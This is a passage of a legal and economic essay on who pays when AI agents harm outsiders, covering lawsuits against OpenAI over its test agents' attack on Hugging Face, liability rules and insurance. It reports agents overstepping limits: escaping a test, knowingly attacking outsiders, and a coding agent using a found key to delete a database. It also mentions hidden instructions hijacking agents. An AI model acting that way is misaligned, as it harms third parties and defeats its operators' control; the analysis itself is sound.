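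This is a good answer as far as money is concerned. It works less well when a provider can't tell harmful traffic from unusual traffic, because charging more does not help a customer whose legitimate messages the provider blocks by mistake. Lichtman and Posner recognise this problem elsewhere, when they argue against making telephone companies liable for crank calls, partly because trying to stop those calls would interfere with too many ordinary ones.

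Chandler also worries about how providers might use their new controls. One Canadian provider blocked its subscribers' access to the website of its employees' union during a labour dispute. Smaller providers might struggle to pay for security measures, and botnets could move to countries with weaker rules. Chandler still favours liability, but suggests that providers concentrate on stopping attacks as they leave the network, which intrudes less on customers than inspecting their computers.

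### What courts and legislatures did

American providers mostly escaped liability. In the early 1990s, courts had treated a provider that left its customers' posts alone like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or should know of the defamation. In 1995, a New York court treated the provider Prodigy more like a publisher because it removed some posts. Providers therefore had a reason not to look for harmful material.

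In 1996 Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating a provider as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. A federal appeals court read the section very broadly in 1997, and other courts followed. Lichtman and Posner argue that Congress meant to protect providers from liability as publishers, and that providers who knew or should have known about the harm should still be responsible.

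In *Green v. America Online* (2003), the court extended the immunity to malicious software. John Green said he lost five hours of work and about $400 when another user sent him a program that froze his computer. The court rejected his negligence claim against AOL because the program counted as "information". Lichtman and Posner object that Congress was worried about providers having to judge defamation, which depends on context, and that a program that shuts down computers is easier to recognise.

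Section 230 was not the only obstacle to liability. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), athletes who had been secretly filmed in locker rooms sued the companies that hosted the websites selling the videos. They had won more than $500 million from the sellers but had little hope of collecting it. The court compared the hosts to landlords and delivery companies, which rarely have to protect strangers from their customers. Rustad and Koenig attribute the decision to section 230, while Lichtman and Posner say it rested on this older rule. If Lichtman and Posner are right, repealing section 230 alone would not have helped the athletes.

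Lichtman and Posner agree that these hosts should not have been liable, because they could not easily tell the videos from legal ones. But they think providers can have a duty to strangers. Drivers have to watch out for pedestrians they have never met, and a provider that could cheaply stop an attack passing through its equipment is in a similar position.

Copyright owners had more protection than victims of other online harms. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that hosts copied material keeps its immunity only if it promptly removes the material after learning of it. European law similarly required providers to take down objectionable material, and Rustad and Koenig wanted the United States to extend that approach to other harms. They found that no consumer had won anything from a provider in an American lawsuit over online harm in the first half of 2004, when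 consumers filed more than 24,000 complaints about internet fraud.

NAAG's *Improving Cybersecurity By Applying Consumer Protection Laws to Software* explains that software makers, too, are almost never liable for security flaws, because of the strict terms in their licences. A licence should not bind a third party who never accepted it, but the third party still has to overcome the other objections to liability. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) finds that users still bear most of the harm from software problems.

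There was hardly any law on the liability of people whose computers were hijacked. Owens, writing about computer infections in a Canadian law journal, noted that "little case law pertains". More than a decade later, Heverly was still reasoning by analogy from cases about stolen cars.

#### Duties through regulation

DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) separates tort liability, where a victim sues, from liability based on regulation. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to find the culprit and prove a loss. Brenner and Clarke wanted to go further and impose criminal penalties on computer users and access providers who failed to take reasonable security measures.

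Governments have mostly chosen narrower rules. Heverly mentions American medical and financial regulations, guidance from the Federal Trade Commission and state laws, which apply mainly to large organisations. He found no statute that gave the owners of hijacked computers a clear duty to the victims of flooding attacks. Finland addressed the problem much more directly by requiring internet providers to deal with known infections, as described earlier.

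Regulation can also help plaintiffs by defining reasonable care. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) quotes a White House review saying that no legal "standard of care" yet existed for cyberspace. The European Union has since moved to make software makers liable for defective products, as Risky Business reports in *The EU Throws a Hand Grenade on Software Liability*.

### When the operator's own agent does the harm

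Several of these objections are weaker if nobody has hijacked the agent. In the museum's case, the operator chose the task and started the agent, and the agent's script caused the whole outage.

| Objection | Does it still apply to the operator? |
| --- | --- |
| A criminal came in between | No, unless someone else took control of the agent |
| No duty to protect strangers | Much weaker, because the operator created the danger |
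| Nobody can prove which machine caused the harm | Much weaker, if one operator's agents did everything |
| The loss is only financial | Yes |
| Fear of liability leads to too much blocking | Weaker for the operator, but still strong for model providers and cloud hosts |

The Hand formula also gives a different answer. Suppose an uncapped script has a 2% chance of taking the museum's website offline, and an outage would cost $1,000 in lost ticket sales. The expected loss is $20. If limiting the script to one request every two seconds costs $5 in labor, an operator who doesn't do it is negligent. If the outage happens, the operator is responsible for all $1,000, because no other machines contributed to it.

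Lost ticket sales are still a purely financial loss. The museum could cite *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, which involved automated software collecting information from eBay's website. The court was concerned that eBay's servers would fail if other companies did the same. The museum's server did fail, so the museum would have stronger evidence of harm than eBay did. But an operator could reply that he never meant to overload it.

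If hidden instructions on a web page turned the agent against the museum, a criminal would again be involved, and the operator would resemble the owner who left the keys in the car. The operator would find it hard to argue that the hijacking was unforeseeable, because OpenAI's guide to internet access for Codex warns users about hidden instructions.

Hamdani's concern about blocking largely disappears when the operator pays, because the operator also benefits from the agent's work. It remains serious for model providers, which might refuse even more security work if they feared lawsuits. The filters of commercial models had already hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its systems.

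Lichtman and Posner's main argument for holding someone other than the culprit liable still applies when an agent's operator is anonymous or has no money. Shambaugh could not have sued the person behind MJ Rathbun without finding out who it was. A model provider would be easier to find if the victim knew which one the agent used, and it would be more likely to have the money to pay damages.

But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits could discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which would be especially harmful because society depends on them to find those risks. Anthropic discovered its agents' attacks on outsiders by searching its own records, and the organisations it had contacted by July had not noticed them. A company that expected each discovery to bring a lawsuit might search less thoroughly.

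Lichtman and Posner foresaw a similar problem with internet providers, which might keep fewer records to avoid creating evidence. They suggested making inadequate records independent grounds for liability, or requiring the provider to prove it had taken enough care. Either rule would give a model provider a reason to keep its logs, but a court would find it much harder to decide how thoroughly the provider should have searched them.

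## Who is liable when an agent attacks an outsider

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by an American state over the incident. Hugging Face has not sued. At the end of July, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being and asked policymakers to think about the legal framework, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). The first cases about an agent's attack come from a state government and a public-interest law group, neither of which the agents attacked.

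### California's suit

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

- removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight;
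- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had got out and were misusing third parties' resources;
- broke its own internal policies;
- misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it kept such tests under strict control.

Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges attacks on other outsiders, including foreign government databases that hold health information. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

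OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that California's suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also spoke about the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement. With a million recipients, the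 penalties would total $5 billion.

None of this would compensate Hugging Face. Restitution returns money that a company improperly obtained, and OpenAI obtained none from its victim. The court orders could still protect future victims by requiring specific precautions.

The nuisance claim fits harm to third parties better than the deception claim does. Bonta argues that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is a legal version of the externality argument. California has used nuisance law against manufacturers before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to deal with lead paint in homes. But that paint was already in a great many homes, whereas OpenAI can argue that its tests harmed a few companies and that it has since fixed the cause.

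The deception claim is about what OpenAI told people, so it would not apply to a company that made no promises about safety. MLex (2026) also reports that observers think consumer-protection law may not fit internal tests of products that were not for sale.

The case has barely begun. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so OpenAI's first formal answer was not yet due in early December. Bonta was still presenting the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

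### Why computer-crime law fits badly

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, could apply to a company whose agent breaks in without human instruction. The Act may be hard to apply in that case because its hacking offences require intent or knowledge. A hostile operator who uses an agent as a tool to break into a company clearly has intent, but an operator who learns of the break-in a week later may have had neither intent nor knowledge.

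Bruce Schneier has compared the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, tried to limit how often his worm would infect the same machine, but he set the limit badly, and the worm disabled thousands of computers. He argued that he had never meant to damage anything, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute then required only that he intend the unauthorised access.

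Morris's worm and OpenAI's agents both did far more harm than their makers expected, but Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI told its agents to attack simulated ones. Prosecutors could not use the same reasoning to convict OpenAI unless they could show that somebody there intended or knew about the agents' access to outsiders' computers.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway.

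Victims can also sue under the federal Act, but they face the same requirement. The Act bars suits over negligent software design, which is roughly what many victims of an agent would want to allege.

#### The suit by LASST

Seven weeks before the state sued, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, invoked California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST argued that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth) (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

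Wilful blindness will be hard to prove, because the people who led OpenAI's response in early July had not heard about the agents' message board. That looks more like poor communication than a decision not to find out. LASST has a better argument about the later tests, because OpenAI restarted them two days after learning that agents had taken over the package service.

LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about foreseeability. If a statute requires proof that OpenAI knew, the plaintiff must still prove it.

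Another problem for the group is that it was not a victim. It sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes that injury as dozens of hours that staff diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public. The argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation could sue under this law after spending staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission.

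LASST seeks court orders rather than damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. That order might not have prevented the July attack, for the same reason that the statute fits the attack badly. An order to keep test agents off the internet, or to have a person watch them, would be more useful because OpenAI could breach it even without knowing what its agents were doing.

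OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling in it seems to have appeared by early December.

#### Ferguson on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejects the idea that agents act for themselves. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his remarks at an event in Austin on 25 September, where he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what somebody told it to do.

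That is a poor description of the attack on Hugging Face, in which many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. Ferguson's claim is more defensible if he means that people remain responsible for the tools they use. Every agent in these cases used a model, credentials and network access that some company had given it or failed to secure.

He suggested that the FTC could use its existing powers, including its powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. His remarks have no legal force, and his record suggests that he would not hold model providers liable for everything. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed a case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that a company that sells a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order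 against Rytr in December 2025. By the end of September 2026, the FTC had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Four rules for one deleted database

If the requirement to show intent is the obstacle, victims need a liability rule that does not depend on it. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect most civil suits to rely on negligence, but scholars have proposed several alternatives. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) covers the LASST suit alongside Anthropic's warning to investors that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

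The rules are easier to compare by applying them to one accident. Brinsa describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent had trouble with a login, found a key for the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but nothing required a person to confirm the deletion.

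PocketOS lost its own data, but an agent could also delete an outsider's. Suppose a three-person design firm uses a coding tool that runs on a hosted model, and asks the tool's agent to clear out old cloud storage. The agent finds a key that a freelancer left in a shared folder after a job for a museum, and uses it to delete the museum's database of members and ticket sales. The museum, which has never heard of the design firm, spends $60,000 on refunds and rebuilding its records.

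| Rule | Whom the museum would sue | What it would have to show | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The firm, and perhaps the toolmaker or model provider | The defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution | It could well win against the firm |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The firm or the model provider | The activity is uncommon and very dangerous even when done carefully | It would probably lose |
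| Responsibility as for an employee | The firm | The agent was doing the firm's work | It would win, if a court applied the rule to software |
| Product liability | The toolmaker or model provider | A defect in the product caused the loss | Uncertain, because it lost only data |

#### Negligence

Suppose the chance of such an accident was 1% a year, and the firm could have searched its folders for stray keys and had someone approve each deletion for $300 a year. The expected loss was 1% × $60,000 = $600 a year, more than the precautions cost, so the firm was negligent under the Hand formula. If the precautions had cost $800 a year, the firm would not have been negligent, and the museum would have borne the whole loss.

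The museum would also have to show that the accident was foreseeable. Calo thinks this should be easier for future victims, because later defendants can't point to a lack of precedent as OpenAI could. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) argued that OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated, which is the kind of argument a plaintiff would need.

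Negligence law encourages firms to take precautions that a court can identify, but it does much less to discourage them from running many agents. A firm that takes every reasonable precaution but runs 100 agents instead of one will cause far more accidents and owe no damages for them. Economists have long used this point to argue for strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

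#### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. They usually ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a very serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI this way. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah told AFP that some people would apply strict liability whenever a company's agent breaks out and causes damage, while others would ask whether the company was careless.

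The design firm would not meet the usual legal test, because coding agents are common and deleting a database does not physically hurt anyone. OpenAI's July test is a better candidate, because few organisations run hundreds of hacking agents with the safety filters off, and such agents could plausibly damage a hospital's systems or a power grid. A court would still have to accept a risk of physical harm as enough, since the actual losses were stolen credentials and servers that had to be rebuilt.

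The rule seems reasonable if it is limited to tests of dangerous abilities, because the developer chooses to run the test and can decide how many agents to launch. If the rule applied to every office that uses a coding agent, it would cover a great deal of ordinary work.

#### Responsibility as for an employee

An employer is often liable for what its employees do in their work, even if it had forbidden the act. Weil points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now.

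Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think this difference is a mistake. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that a company should not owe outsiders less care when it replaces a person with a program. Programs have no intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention could let the people and companies that use them escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would instead judge a program's conduct by an objective standard, as courts already do when they ask what a reasonable person would have done or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Those who use the program would then be liable for what it does.

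Under the employer rule, the design firm would have to pay the $60,000 because the agent was clearing out storage, as the firm had asked, and did it badly. The museum would not have to prove what precautions the firm could have taken, which is a big advantage because the evidence is in the firm's files and the provider's logs. If the firm ran 100 agents, it would have to pay for each accident they caused.

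Deciding when an agent has acted outside its task would be harder. Courts usually don't hold an employer liable for what an employee does while pursuing personal business. Since an agent has none, a court might hold the operator liable for everything the agent did, or might excuse the operator for any act far enough from the task. Under the second approach, OpenAI could argue that attacking Hugging Face was not part of an exercise on simulated targets.

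Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more cautious about the comparison. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he uses the law and economics of agency to identify the problems that arise when someone delegates work, such as knowing less than the agent and having to give it discretion. But he argues that employers' usual solutions (bonuses, monitoring and dismissal) may fail with AI agents that act very quickly, on a large scale and for reasons nobody can interpret.

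That is a good objection to relying on supervision, but it leaves open who should pay when supervision fails. The firm chose to use the agent and benefits from it, while the museum had no say. For ordinary accidents, the employer rule therefore seems better than negligence, as long as the firm can recover some of the money from a toolmaker or provider that was also at fault.

#### Product liability

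Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, and both bystanders and buyers can claim. The museum might argue that the coding tool was defective because it let an agent delete a database without confirmation. It would usually have to show that a safer design was practical, which should not be difficult because a confirmation step is easy to add.

The harder questions are whether software is a product and whether the museum's loss is a kind that courts compensate. American courts long treated software as a service or as information, though in 2025 a federal judge let product claims proceed over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI. That year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law that would treat AI systems as products. Florida is testing a similar idea in its suit over ChatGPT, which includes claims for negligence, strict liability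 and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That suit is not about the agents' attack. Even if these efforts succeed, courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in product cases, as in negligence cases.

The model provider has a better defence than the toolmaker because it supplied a general model and did not decide to let a deletion go through without confirmation. A plaintiff would have to point to a flaw in the model itself, such as a tendency to use any key it finds. Anthropic's decision to leave one kind of training task out of Mythos 5 shows what evidence of such a flaw might look like.

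### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software and AI systems as products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although one that is substantially modified later can count as a new product.

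Under the revised directive, a manufacturer is liable if a defective product causes harm, even if the manufacturer was careful. It remains liable after the sale for defects that arise from updates or other things it controls. This matters for a hosted model, which the provider can change at any time.

The directive also helps victims of an agent with evidence, since few of them could otherwise explain what went wrong inside a model. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

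But the museum cannot use any of this, because only natural persons, meaning human beings, can claim for their own losses. Nor can Hugging Face. The directive also limits the kinds of harm that count:

| Victim and loss | Covered by the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| A person whose family photographs a defective agent deletes | Yes |
| A person who suffers a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
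| A freelancer who loses a database used for work | No |
| A museum or company that loses its records | No |
| A volunteer whose reputation suffers, without a medical injury | No |

The directive normally does not cover the operator either. The design firm did not make the tool, so even an individual victim would have to claim against the toolmaker or provider and show that the product was defective, not just badly used. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable.

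Businesses can sue under each member state's ordinary law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, so it might have helped the museum more than the directive that passed.

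In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. European law therefore gives more help to a person who loses family photographs than to a company that loses its whole customer database.

### What insurers will cover

An ordinary business liability policy is a bad fit for a claim by the museum against the design firm. These policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, and many American policies state that electronic data is not physical property. A cyber policy is more likely to pay, but it may cover only failures of the firm's own security, and not an agent that used a valid key on somebody else's account.

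Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that would apply to almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

Other companies have started to insure AI. In 2025, Armilla began selling a policy, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI product performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies could protect outsiders by paying victims and by charging careless operators more. In the museum's case, the firm's expected liability was $600 a year. If an insurer charged $900, but only $400 to firms that required approval for deletions, the firm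 could save $500 on its premium by spending $300 on that precaution.

Insurers are nervous partly because so many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms like this one. In a normal year it can expect 100 claims, or $6 million. If a bad model update made agents at a fifth of the firms delete a stranger's database, the insurer would face 2,000 claims at once, or $120 million. An insurer can spread the risk of house fires across many customers because the fires seldom start together, but a fault in a shared model could hit many customers at once, as an earthquake does.

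Insurance also does little about intentional harm. Policies normally exclude crimes the customer commits on purpose, and a hostile operator is unlikely to buy insurance.

### Losses that nobody can collect

Even a perfect rule for deciding who is liable fails if the defendant cannot pay. Suppose the design firm has only $20,000. The museum would recover at most a third of its loss, and the firm would have less reason to be careful. It could lose no more than $20,000, so it would value a 1% risk at $200 and skip the $300 precaution.

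Compulsory insurance would correct this, as it does for drivers. Making the model provider pay whatever the operator could not would also correct it, but Hamdani's concern about too much blocking would then apply again. Compulsory insurance seems better for firms that let agents delete data, publish code or spend money without approval, but requiring it of everyone who uses an agent to read web pages would cost more than it was worth.

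Neither method helps against an operator nobody can identify, such as the person behind MJ Rathbun. Victims of hit-and-run accidents face the same problem, and many countries compensate them from a fund that motor insurers finance. A similar fund for agents would need a way to check that an agent had caused the loss. Without one, it would attract claims for losses with other causes, such as a database that someone deleted by mistake.

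The largest losses could exceed what any company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs tests with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though that is a fifth of the expected damage.

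Weil would make developers pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In this example, the developer ignores $950 million of expected damage. If the same carelessness is also expected to cause ten smaller accidents, a court could add $95 million to the damages in each. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of accident he means, because it did limited harm but exposed a risk of much greater harm.

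Courts would struggle to do this on their own. Nobody knows the probability of the larger disaster, and opposing expert witnesses would probably give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. The museum lost $60,000, so its punitive damages would usually be less than $600,000, far short of $95 million.

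AI developers could also share the cost of harm, as American nuclear operators do. Since 1957, the law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and they must now also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability beyond that. A similar pool would give each AI developer a reason to worry about the others' tests. But it wouldn't cover an attack by someone running an open-weight model at home unless the developers agreed to pay for harm that none of them had caused.
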